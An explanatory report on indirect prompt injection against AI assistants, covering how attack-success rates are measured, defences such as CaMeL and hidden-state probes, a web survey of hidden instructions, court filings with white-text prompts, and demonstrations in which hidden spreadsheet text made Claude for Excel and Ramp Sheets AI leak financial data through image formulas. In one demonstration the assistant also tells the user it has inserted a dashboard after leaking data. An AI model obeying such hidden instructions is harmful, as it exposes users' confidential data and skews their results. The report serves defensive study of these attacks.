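The rates for Opus 5 and Astra come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust. GPT-5.6 Sol was included in both tests, and its rate was 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's results and 27.0 per cent in the other test. That 7-point difference is larger than the 6.5 points between Opus 5 and Astra. The tests may have differed in their mix of attacks, their safeguards or the version of Sol they used. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models.

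How models rank for robustness can change from one test to another. The passage in Schneier on Security describes the other GPT-5.6 variants as less robust than Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol was the least robust in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, where attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time on Sol, 3.32 per cent on Terra and 2.94 per cent on Luna.

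Astra's rate in OpenAI's internal test was 0.21 per cent, about a fortieth of its rate in the Gray Swan test. Part of the gap arises because the internal figure is an average over single attacks, while the Gray Swan figure allows 15 attempts. The source of the attacks may also contribute. The internal attacks come from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. Models usually do better against the kind of attack they were trained on. The Gray Swan set doesn't fully test Astra against a determined attacker either, because its attacks date from the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so their writers could not have targeted the finished model's particular weaknesses.

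Attack success rates can differ greatly depending only on whether attempts or environments are counted. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments and reported that 1.4 per cent of all attacks worked against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. With ten environments, for example, that would be 14 successes in 1,000 attacks. Those successes could all be in one environment or spread across all ten, so the attacker could have broken into anywhere from 10 to 100 per cent of the environments.

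The type of task matters at least as much. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Tests also define success differently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Gray Swan competition, in which an attack also had to stay concealed from the user to count as a success. Without that condition, more attacks on the same model would count.

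Some developers publish far fewer injection test results than others. VentureBeat compared the documents available in spring 2026 and found tests for four kinds of task in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, one kind in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, and none in Google's card for its Gemini 3 models. A model with no published rate may resist injection better or worse than one with a published rate of 20 per cent.

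No attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If these scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But test scenarios aren't a random sample, and attackers look for situations that the testers left out.

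For people who work with spreadsheets and reports, the larger gap is in which harms the tests cover. OpenAI lists data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments among the harms in the Gray Swan test. The list doesn't include wrong totals or slanted recommendations, which are the most likely harms when an assistant only reads files and answers questions. An agent could refuse every harmful action on the list and still apply a false exchange rate.

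Comparisons within one test are much safer because the attacks, the number of attempts and the counting rule are the same for every model. It is reasonable to say that Astra resisted this set of attacks about three times as well as Sol, and that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8, whose rate was 5.5 per cent.

### Low rates and many attempts

Developers report rates for several numbers of attempts because an attacker can often try again. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

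1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once within 69 attempts, and about a 63 per cent chance within 100. At 0.2 per cent, Opus 5's single-attempt rate in the Gray Swan test, reaching better than even odds takes 347 attempts. Needing about five times as many attempts may deter someone who has to write each one by hand, but not someone who automates them.

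Measured rates often rise more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that model at three attempt counts. The last column shows the formula's predictions based on the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
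| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. If ten scenarios each have a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will break into about 63 per cent of them. If nine scenarios are immune and attacks on the tenth succeed 10 per cent of the time, the average rate is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts at each will almost certainly break into the tenth and none of the others. The total is then only 10 per cent, although people who use the assistant in the tenth way are at greater risk than in the first case.

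Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern when it operates a computer. If each attempt had a constant 17.8 per cent chance of success, the success rate would reach 86 per cent after ten attempts, but the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Some of those scenarios probably resist nearly everything this attacker can produce.

Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts then have a better chance than the first. This learning requires feedback. An attacker with his own copy of the assistant can practise in private until an attack works, then use only that version on the victim. A single-attempt success rate averaged over many attacks would badly understate that victim's risk.

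The contractor who sends an invoice table to one analyst may get only one try with her, but he can send the same table to 100 companies. If the average chance of misleading a company is 1 per cent, he can expect the table to mislead one of them, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the table misleads at least one company, and it will rarely mislead more than three or four. If all 100 companies use the same assistant and it always responds to the table in the same way, there is a 99 per cent chance that the table misleads none of them and a 1 per cent chance that it misleads them all.

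## Tests of defences

A defence can act before the model receives the contractor's hidden sentence, while the model processes it, or afterwards, when the assistant is about to act. Any test of a defence needs to measure both the attack success rate with the defence switched on and *utility*, the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completes. Both are needed because an assistant that refused every request would stop every attack but complete no tasks.

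Many researchers take both numbers from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools for office work, banking, travel and team chat. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 test cases, each of which combines one of those tasks with an injected instruction.

### Comparing the text with the page

*PhantomLint* looks for hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages by comparing the extracted text with the page a person would see. It first checks each block of text against a list of ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, mostly requests for a favourable review of a paper or a job candidate. If a block is close in meaning to one of them, the tool renders that part of the page as an image and runs character recognition on it. If the suspicious words are in the extracted text but missing from the image, the tool reports them. This works however the words were hidden, and in 26 purpose-made documents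 it caught white text, text off the page and deceptive fonts.

The tool raised three false alarms on 3,257 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, a rate of 0.092 per cent. Among 119 real documents, it flagged all 113 with hidden prompts and none of the six with visible ones. Its main drawback was speed. A conference paper took 68 seconds on average on a 2021 laptop, so the full set took about 62 hours. A recruiter could screen CVs overnight at that speed, but few people would wait a minute for an assistant to open a file.

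The perfect score on real documents probably overstates the tool's accuracy, because the search for those documents used phrases much like those on the tool's list. The conference papers also don't show how many prompts the tool misses, since nobody had an independent count. The list also limits what the tool can find. A hidden credit of €4,000 resembles none of the ten phrases, so it would never reach the image comparison. Without the list, the tool would report every hidden difference, including harmless ones.

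For other formats, *PhantomLint* suggests converting the file to PDF first. That would be a poor check on the buyer's workbook, because the PDF would normally leave out supplier A's hidden row, while an assistant reading the original file would still receive it.

### Marking outside text and training the model

Developers can also leave the file unchanged and tell the model which text to distrust. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two simple ways to do this, a warning about injections in the system prompt and a reminder attached to every tool result, next to the outside text. The tests used eight of the hardest combinations of attack and instructions in AgentDojo's banking and travel tasks, with 3,408 attack trials and 291 ordinary runs for each model and method. Each cell below gives the attack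 success rate, then utility, in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Warning in system prompt | Reminder with each tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7 / 50.7 | 8.0 / 52.8 | 8.5 / 47.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 / 65.6 | 38.8 / 72.2 | 18.2 / 68.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0 / 70.6 | 26.3 / 65.9 | 15.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6 / 92.4 | 3.4 / 92.4 | 0.1 / 89.0 |

The reminder nearly eliminated these attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model but did not reduce them on the smallest one. Neither method reduced utility much, and with 291 runs, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Marking outside text may therefore give a vendor a good defence or almost none, depending on the model.

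*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports a test of training as a defence, which changes the model itself. The test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and AgentDojo's easiest tasks. The model was trained first on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse ones. The attack success rate fell from 4.24 per cent to 0.91 per cent after the first stage and to zero after the second. The share of attacked cases in which the model still completed the user's task rose from 25 per cent to 32 per cent, then fell to 28 per cent.

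The untrained model failed at three quarters of what its users asked, which makes its 4.24 per cent less impressive. A weak model may resist an attack only because it can't carry out the attacker's instruction either. This may also explain Qwen3.5-2B's low rate in the table. Larger models need separate tests, such as those in the developers' system cards.

### Detecting an injection inside the model

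While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *hidden states*, or activations. Dong and colleagues tested whether these numbers reveal an injection before the model has written anything. Their detector, a *linear probe*, multiplies each number in the list *h* by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · h + b

A standard function then turns *z* into a probability that the latest tool result contains an injection. In training, the correct answer depended on whether the result contained an injection, not on whether the model obeyed it.

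The researchers trained each probe on 8 of 92 combinations of task area, attack and developer's instructions, then tested it on 16 in which all three were new. Across eight models, ranging from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979, which means they ranked a moment with an injection above one without in 93 to 98 per cent of pairs.

Without a defence, Qwen3-8B followed the hardest attacks almost half the time, even though its hidden states distinguished injected from clean results. The researchers call this a "knowledge–action gap". To close the gap, they automatically inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. The attack success rate fell from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 per cent to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Utility rose slightly to 69.1 per cent on Qwen3-8B and fell from 92.4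 to 89.7 per cent on Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the warning every time stopped about as many attacks but cut Qwen3-8B's utility to 54.3 per cent, so the probe helped mainly by limiting disruption to ordinary work.

Only someone who runs a model can read its hidden states, so outsiders cannot probe a commercial assistant directly. But when Qwen3-8B processed transcripts from other models, a probe on its hidden states did about as well as probes on those models' own hidden states. A company could perhaps run a small open model alongside a closed one as a detector.

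All these attacks contained instructions, and on several models the probe's score closely tracked the model's own assessment that a tool result contained a directive or malicious instructions, neither of which is present in a false exchange rate. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks without instructions in 3,520 runs of research agents in a closed test environment. The attacker planted pages that introduced an invented standard for comparing the candidates. The attacker's candidate ranked first in 16 to 28 per cent of reports, while ordinary prompt injection with the same budget was nearly ineffective. Injection detection failed against the invented standard. Prompting the agents to verify claims helped but clearly reduced their utility.

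### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

A filter that catches 95 of the 100 attacks in a benchmark does not stop an attacker who keeps trying until he finds one of the other five. Developers also tend to adjust their defences until the published attacks fail, which raises the score but does not necessarily help against new attacks.

Defences that work well against fixed attacks often do much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Luo and colleagues found this with their own defence, although the probes kept high scores in two adaptive tests.

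### Fixing the actions before reading the file

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is built on the assumption that injected text will sometimes fool a model, and it limits what can happen next. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the buyer asks her assistant to compare the two quotes in her workbook and email a summary to her manager.

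1. A *privileged* model receives her request but not the workbook. It writes a short program for the task in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It opens the workbook and stores the contents where the privileged model can't read them.
3. When a step requires understanding the contents, the interpreter passes them to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, and stores its answer.
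4. The interpreter tags every stored value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from others inherits their tags.
5. Before running a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy. It then allows the action, refuses it or asks the user.

For the buyer's request, the program might be:

```
quotes  = open_workbook("quotes")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Compare the two quotes", quotes)
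send_email(to=manager, body=summary)
```

Suppose A's hidden row contains an instruction to email B's prices to A. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send email. The program has no line that emails A, and nothing in the workbook can add one.

The tags deal with a subtler attack. Willison proposed separating the two models in 2023, but without tags, and DeepMind's researchers pointed out a gap in his design. In their example, a user asks for a document to be sent to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the program would send the document there. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from the notes, so a policy can stop the email.

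But A's hidden row can still make the quarantined model write that A is the better choice. The program then emails this summary to the manager, as planned. The tags show that the summary came from the workbook, but a summary unaffected by the hidden row would have the same tags. A policy against sending anything derived from the workbook would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the buyer from completing the task.

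A stricter format for the answer doesn't solve this. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a related Microsoft system that can restrict the quarantined model's output to, say, a number or a choice from a list. This makes it harder for an injected instruction to spread to later steps. But the buyer's question has only two possible answers, so an attacker can still reverse the result by changing one letter.

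CaMeL protects strongly against unwanted actions, but it fails many ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of AgentDojo's 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. That comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, who have some interest in the result. In *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 cases the program didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix. In at least 17, a policy blocked a harmless task. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than warnings or filters, because the model has to write a whole program.

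The protection also depends on the policies. FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo with suitable policies on, but Costa and colleagues found that with the policy checks off, FIDES and every other design they tried let attacks through. Someone has to write and update those policies, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can.

### Successors to CaMeL

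An assistant that operates a computer through its screen can't easily plan ahead, because what will appear isn't known in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues had the planner write one large program with a branch for each expected situation. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of the strongest models.

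An attacker still can't add a step to such a program, but he can imitate a situation the planner expected. Many plans include a step to close a cookie notice, so an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Like the wrong summary, the attack supplies a false value to a plan that runs as written.

CaMeLoT checks the whole program before any of it runs, so it can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring human approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a test built around such rules, it caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. But it checks only the order of steps and where the data came from, so it would pass the program that emails the wrong summary.

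Other designs relax the separation to make the agent more useful. In *Twin Agent* (2026), the model that reads outside content sends short hints to the model that acts, and a detector screens each hint. The paper calls this "secure-by-design", but the design relies on an assumption about probability, that short injections rarely work on strong models. *PlanGuard* (2026) compares each proposed action with a plan from an isolated model. The paper acknowledges that an attacker may still alter the details of an approved action when those details have to come from outside content, as Bob's address did.

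### Asking the user

CaMeL can show an approval prompt when its policy doesn't recognise a recipient. Willison warns that people who constantly get such requests start approving everything, and Costa and colleagues add that an attacker can trick the user into approving. Neither measured how often this happens.

If each of the 17 harmless tasks blocked in Nikolaou and colleagues' test had instead produced one prompt, the user would have seen a prompt in about one harmless task in six. At that rate, if one task in 1,000 carried an attack, the user would see around 175 unnecessary prompts for every one about an actual attack. Vendors can improve what a prompt shows, and Anthropic has redesigned the one in Claude for Excel, but this doesn't help users who have stopped reading the prompts.

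### Closing a route and lowering the odds

For a leak through a spreadsheet formula, two things have to happen:

P(leak) = P(model follows the text) × P(data gets out, given that it does)

Suppose a model follows injected text 20 per cent of the time, and the resulting formula always sends data out. If the vendor blocks all network requests from formulas, injected text can't leak data that way, however persuasive it is. But the model still follows injected text 20 per cent of the time, so an attacker who wants a wrong total succeeds as often as before. If the vendor instead trains the model to follow such text only 2 per cent of the time, leaks and wrong totals both become ten times rarer but remain possible.

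Blocking one route for stealing data can leave others open. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an isolated environment that still permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can cause the data to be sent in a plausible message. Likewise, a spreadsheet vendor that blocks IMAGE also has to deal with WEBSERVICE and every other function that contacts an outside address.

When a vendor says it has fixed an issue, or releases mitigations, as Microsoft did twice for Word, outsiders need to know which factor changed. A researcher can check fairly easily whether a route is closed by typing the formula into a cell and seeing whether the program makes the request, without involving the model. Checking whether a model has become less susceptible takes many attempts with varied wording, before and after the change. If the original demonstration stops working, the vendor may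 have made the model more robust, or may only have set a filter to detect that one sentence.

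## Hidden instructions found in real documents and web pages

In an experiment, researchers write the injected text, choose the AI system that reads it and compare its answers, but someone who finds hidden instructions in a real document or web page often has only the text. Establishing that an AI system read the text requires further evidence, such as a log of what the system received. Even then, it takes separate evidence to show that the text changed the system's output, such as a second answer produced without it.

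### A survey of the public web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then sorted the matches and checked them by hand to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the attack. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

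The paper's overall total is higher, at 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages, because it includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched these for the phrases themselves, so the results add examples but can't be used to estimate how common the instructions are. Including them raises the number of hosts from 285 to 2,042. About half of those hosts, 1,018, carry versions of one instruction, which tells AI systems to repeat a fixed text endlessly.

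The websites' own operators placed 80.6 per cent of the Common Crawl instances. Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements, placed 17.6 per cent, and commenters placed the rest. These are still indirect injections, because someone who asks an assistant to summarise the page didn't write the instruction and probably can't see it.

The researchers inferred the purpose of each instance from its wording. An instance can have more than one purpose, so the rows overlap.

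| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system's work | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Because there are only 2,042 hosts in total, at least 1,617 must appear in both of the first two rows. Many of the apparent attackers are therefore probably site owners trying to disrupt programs that copy their pages. There were only 13 attempts at theft, nine of which targeted only the system prompt. The instances most like supplier A's hidden sentence are the 502 instructions to give a positive review and the 48 that promote a job candidate.

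About 70 per cent of the instances were in parts of a web page's data that browsers don't display. More than half of all instances were in HTTP headers, the information that a server sends ahead of the page. Another 4,608 were in the displayed part, but when the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they could see only 236 of them. Styling hid 2,703, and nearly all the others were no longer on the pages. The Internet Archive had copies of some pages from a year before the crawl, and about two thirds of those copies already contained an injection.

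### Whether the web text works

A crawl can't show which AI systems have read a page, so Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 distinct injections to estimate their possible effect. They gave 13 models the pages containing the injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 per cent.

Models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1 per cent when they received its HTML code, which contains clues that the text is hidden. For small models, the plain-text rate was 8.0 per cent. The rate was only 0.2 per cent when models received the server's entire response, but about a quarter of those trials ended in an error, often because the response was too long for the model. In six trials, the model identified the injected instruction and still followed it.

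Extracting text from an office file removes the same kind of clue, so an assistant that reads only the extracted text may be more exposed than one that also receives the formatting. But the web injections are a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do. Many are instructions to produce random numbers or nonsense, which a user who asked for a summary would notice at once. The models also had no tools, so the trials couldn't show whether an injection would lead to an unwanted action.

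The survey's count is a minimum even for the public web, because the survey missed injections with unfamiliar wording, most of those in other languages, and any that a site shows only to AI agents. The number may also have grown since the crawl. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32 per cent more malicious injections on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025.

These findings can't be used to estimate how common hidden instructions are in private office files. Common Crawl can't reach the analyst's shared drive, and the people who write to her have different motives from website owners. A contractor has no reason to stop programs from copying his invoices, but he may want to influence how an AI assistant adds them up. The proportion of invoice tables with hidden instructions could be much higher or lower than one in 124,000.

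### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported prompts whose sole purpose was commercial promotion, a small category in the web survey. Its security researchers examined 60 days of web addresses found in emails and counted about 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The companies had put the prompts in links, typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

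This is similar to injection by document, because an outsider writes the text and the user doesn't know its full content. But the button puts the text where the user's own request belongs, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's request. A defence that marks file contents as untrusted would not help. The user has a better chance of noticing the text, however, because it appears in the link's address and in the assistant's input box.

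The effect could also last longer, because many assistants have a *memory*, a store of facts and preferences that the software adds to the context of later conversations. If the company's request is saved there, it could influence a recommendation weeks after the user clicked the button and forgot about it.

Microsoft's evidence clearly shows that the prompts were in circulation. It doesn't show how many people clicked the links or how many assistants stored the claims, and Microsoft didn't measure any change in the recommendations real users received. Microsoft illustrated the method with an invented website, whose name appeared among an assistant's stored memories. It also says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The post's warning that a reader's assistant "may already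 be compromised" is therefore a reason to check the assistant's memory, but it doesn't indicate how many assistants are affected.

All 31 companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The links come from free tools whose makers advertise them as a way to get cited in AI answers. Much of this text probably comes from marketing departments that see it as an extension of search-engine optimisation. A biased recommendation misleads the user whether a criminal or a marketer is behind it, but someone looking only for criminals would overlook these companies.

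### Hidden text in court filings

Two court cases from 2026 involved hidden text in documents that one side in a dispute had written for others to read. In both, the court confirmed that the hidden text was there and punished the person responsible, but did not find that the text had misled anyone.

In the American case, *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, Matthew Elliott represented himself in the Connecticut Superior Court. A motion he filed in July contained tiny white text instructing any AI system that read it to agree with the motion and treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that Judge Walter Spader found the text after noticing unusual white space in a paper copy. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that the type was 3 points and that the instructions were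 hidden throughout the filing.

The court warned Elliott about hidden text and ordered him to explain himself, but he hid more in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision of 6 August at length. Elliott said he had been auditing the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke. Spader didn't believe him and ordered him to file all further documents in person and on paper.

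Spader wrote that the court does not use AI to review filings, so the text "had no impact on a ruling". He does use AI for other work, and he had Google's Gemini translate the Brazilian decision he cited in support. The defendant's lawyers may have put Elliott's filings into an AI tool. Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, thinks the opposing lawyer is more likely than the judge to read a filing with AI, since lawyers now use AI to summarise pleadings, witness statements and letters from their opponents.

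In May, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, found an instruction to AI systems, written in white text, in the petition that opened a worker's claim against an employer. The instruction was to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge its documents. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the instruction seems to have been written for a tool that drafts the defence rather than one that helps the judge. The defendant never responded to the claim, so there was no defence for the instruction to weaken.

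The court fined the worker's lawyers 10 per cent of the value of the claim, about R$84,250, and reported them to the bar association. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* quotes the court's reasoning that the offence was complete once the lawyers filed the document, whether or not the text had any effect. Spader reached much the same view in Connecticut, writing that "the wrong lies in the attempt".

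Accounts of the Brazilian case differ on how the hidden text was found. Lee and Wood write in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (2026) that Galileu, an AI system used in Brazil's labour courts, flagged the passage and blocked it before the model processed it. Sagin, who chairs a state bar's AI committee, writes that the court noticed something odd about the document's form and revealed the words by changing their colour. Both could be true if a warning from Galileu prompted the court to look. If Lee and Wood are right, the case is a rare example of a filter catching an injection outside a test. Neither account describes the injection changing an output.

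CIJMG, an advisory centre for the courts of the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, published the technical note *O Fenômeno do Prompt Oculto como Nova Modalidade de Litigância de Má-Fé* (2026) on 5 May, a week before the ruling. The centre noted that there were still few decisions on hidden prompts. It recommended that staff check everything an AI tool produces and that the courts consider software to strip hidden text from filings. The state courts of Acre endorsed the note in July, in CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026).

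CIJMG offers judges a standard prompt that instructs the AI tool to ignore commands in the case file, report any it finds, and draft an order imposing the maximum fine. In the same note, CIJMG advises judges to ask the party about the hidden text before imposing that kind of fine. A busy judge might skip that step if the draft already contains the penalty, even though the AI tool could be wrong about what it found.

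### Manuscripts, CVs and private files

Researchers who submit papers have a similar motive to Elliott's, because a reviewer who gives a manuscript to an AI system may adopt its verdict. *PhantomLint* tested its detector on 113 real documents containing hidden prompts, but those documents don't show how common such text is or whether any of it changed a decision. Experiments on AI peer review show that hidden text can change scores, but showing that it got a particular manuscript accepted would require knowing that a reviewer had used AI and what the AI had received.

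The cases in the web survey, Microsoft's report and the two courts show that people with an ordinary interest in an outcome will hide instructions in documents, sometimes under their own names and at some risk to their careers. None is a confirmed case of someone using a spreadsheet or Word file in an office to steal data or falsify a figure. Elliott and the Brazilian lawyers were easy to catch because white text appears when someone selects and copies the whole page, and more careful attempts are less likely to become public.

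For private files, a lack of published cases would be much better evidence against frequent large thefts than against frequent tampering with figures. If large thefts were frequent, some victims would have to notify customers or regulators. An analyst who finds a wrong total will probably blame the model or the formula and correct it. Even if she could prove an attack, her employer would have to be willing to publish the result.

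If only one such incident in 1,000 were ever recognised and made public, the chance that the public would have heard of none after 500 incidents would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportion, so a lack of public reports can't establish whether there have been hundreds of incidents or none.

Most private files are probably clean. Smith points out that most documents in a lawsuit date from before the dispute, when their authors had no reason to write instructions for AI software. The same is true of most files in a company's archive. The risk is concentrated in recent files, such as bids, CVs, invoices and insurance claims, from people who expect an AI system to read them and who gain from a particular answer. A company could learn more by searching those files for hidden text than by waiting for other companies to report attacks.

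## Case reports from spreadsheet assistants

Between November 2025 and May 2026, the security company PromptArmor documented three attacks on spreadsheet assistants from Anthropic, Ramp and OpenAI. In each, text hidden in an imported table made the assistant send the user's data to an outside server. These were demonstrations, not thefts from customers. Two further cases involve Excel and Microsoft's Copilot. An independent researcher reported one, and Microsoft described the other in a security advisory.

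PromptArmor sells AI monitoring, so it benefits from alarming findings, but its reports include screenshots of the formulas and the attacker's server log, which are good evidence that the attacks were possible. The reports don't give the number of attempts, and a company looking for attacks will naturally publish the ones that worked. They therefore can't show how often such an attack would succeed or which vendor's assistant is safest.

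### Claude for Excel

Claude for Excel is an Anthropic add-in that puts a chat panel beside the worksheet. In PromptArmor's *CellShock*, a user builds a financial model in a new workbook and copies a table of industry growth statistics from an outside source into a second sheet. She asks Claude to summarise her model against the industry figures and generate a visualisation. The table contains an instruction in blue text on a blue background.

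Claude could read every sheet in the workbook and, with the user's approval, write to cells. According to Anthropic's late October 2025 help page, *Claude for Excel*, it had no access to other workbooks. But it could write an image formula, which makes Excel contact an outside address.

The hidden instruction described the attacker's server as a tool for drawing charts, to be used if the user asked for a visualisation. The user had just asked for one, so she expected the step in the approval prompt. The prompt was titled "Add visualization" and requested permission for Claude to set a cell range. It did not show the formula or the outside address, so a careful user would have had no reason to refuse.

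Excel can also warn a user before a workbook contacts an outside service, but the warning did not appear. PromptArmor lists five situations in which Excel omits it, including when the user created the workbook on her own computer. Excel treated the whole file as trusted, although a stranger had written part of it. The warning might have appeared if the user had opened the stranger's file directly instead of copying the table into a trusted workbook.

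The formula's address contained a summary of the financial model. The attacker's server log showed revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. The server returned an image of one white pixel, and Claude told the user that it had inserted a professional financial dashboard.

In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the image had loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong and replaced the formula with an ordinary Excel chart. By then the data had already leaked. The formula had been the main evidence in the workbook, and the chart was roughly what the user had asked for, so reviewing the finished sheet would not have revealed the leak.

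Anthropic had warned of this kind of attack before PromptArmor's report. In an October help page, it told customers to use the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets, and not with downloaded templates, vendor files, collaborative documents or data imports. It said that in its own testing it had found "edge scenarios" in which Claude could leak data through formulas, alter financial records or delete data. The page also listed risky functions, including the one PromptArmor used.

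The page that carried the warning also suggested asking Claude to fill a valuation template with data from an uploaded 10-K, the annual report that US companies file with their regulator. Financial analysts spend much of their time on other companies' reports, imported data and shared files. Anthropic could reasonably have replied that the user had ignored a clear instruction, but a customer who followed it strictly would have had to give up much of the work that Anthropic offered the product for. The page also said that users could approve all of Claude's actions, but this was of little use when the approval prompt hid the important part of the action.

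PromptArmor documented the attack on 18 November 2025, during a private trial of the add-in, and reported it to Anthropic. By the time PromptArmor retested the public version on 24 November, Anthropic had added a warning for content that could contact the internet. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* (2026) describes it as a red warning that displays the full formula. Anthropic also expanded its documentation of the risk.

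The retest found two weaknesses in the warning. It didn't always appear when it should have, and PromptArmor suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. The warning also didn't display certain invisible characters, so a formula could contain data that the user couldn't see even in the full text. In its 2026 report, PromptArmor doesn't say whether Anthropic later fixed either weakness.

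If a language model makes that decision, an attacker may be able to influence it too. Ordinary software could instead check each new formula against Anthropic's published list of risky functions and show the warning whenever the formula contains one. This would also produce warnings for harmless formulas, such as those that fetch company logos or exchange rates, but no wording in a cell could prevent the warnings.

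In October, the add-in offered only Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in the demonstration. The public version defaulted to Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor found significantly more resistant but not immune. Users could still select Sonnet 4.5, and the attack still worked on it after the update. The public version also let users upload files and images into the chat, which gave attackers another way to get text to the model.

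### Ramp Sheets AI

Ramp, a US company that sells corporate cards and finance software, offers a web spreadsheet with a built-in assistant called Sheets AI. The demonstration followed almost the same steps as the one with Claude. The user opened a confidential financial model, imported industry statistics into a separate tab and asked the assistant to compare the two. This time the instruction was in white text on a white background.

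Sheets AI could edit the spreadsheet without asking for approval. It followed the hidden instruction and inserted an image formula whose URL contained figures from the financial model. The spreadsheet then contacted the attacker's server, which logged the figures. The user could have found and deleted the formula afterwards, but that would not have recovered the data.

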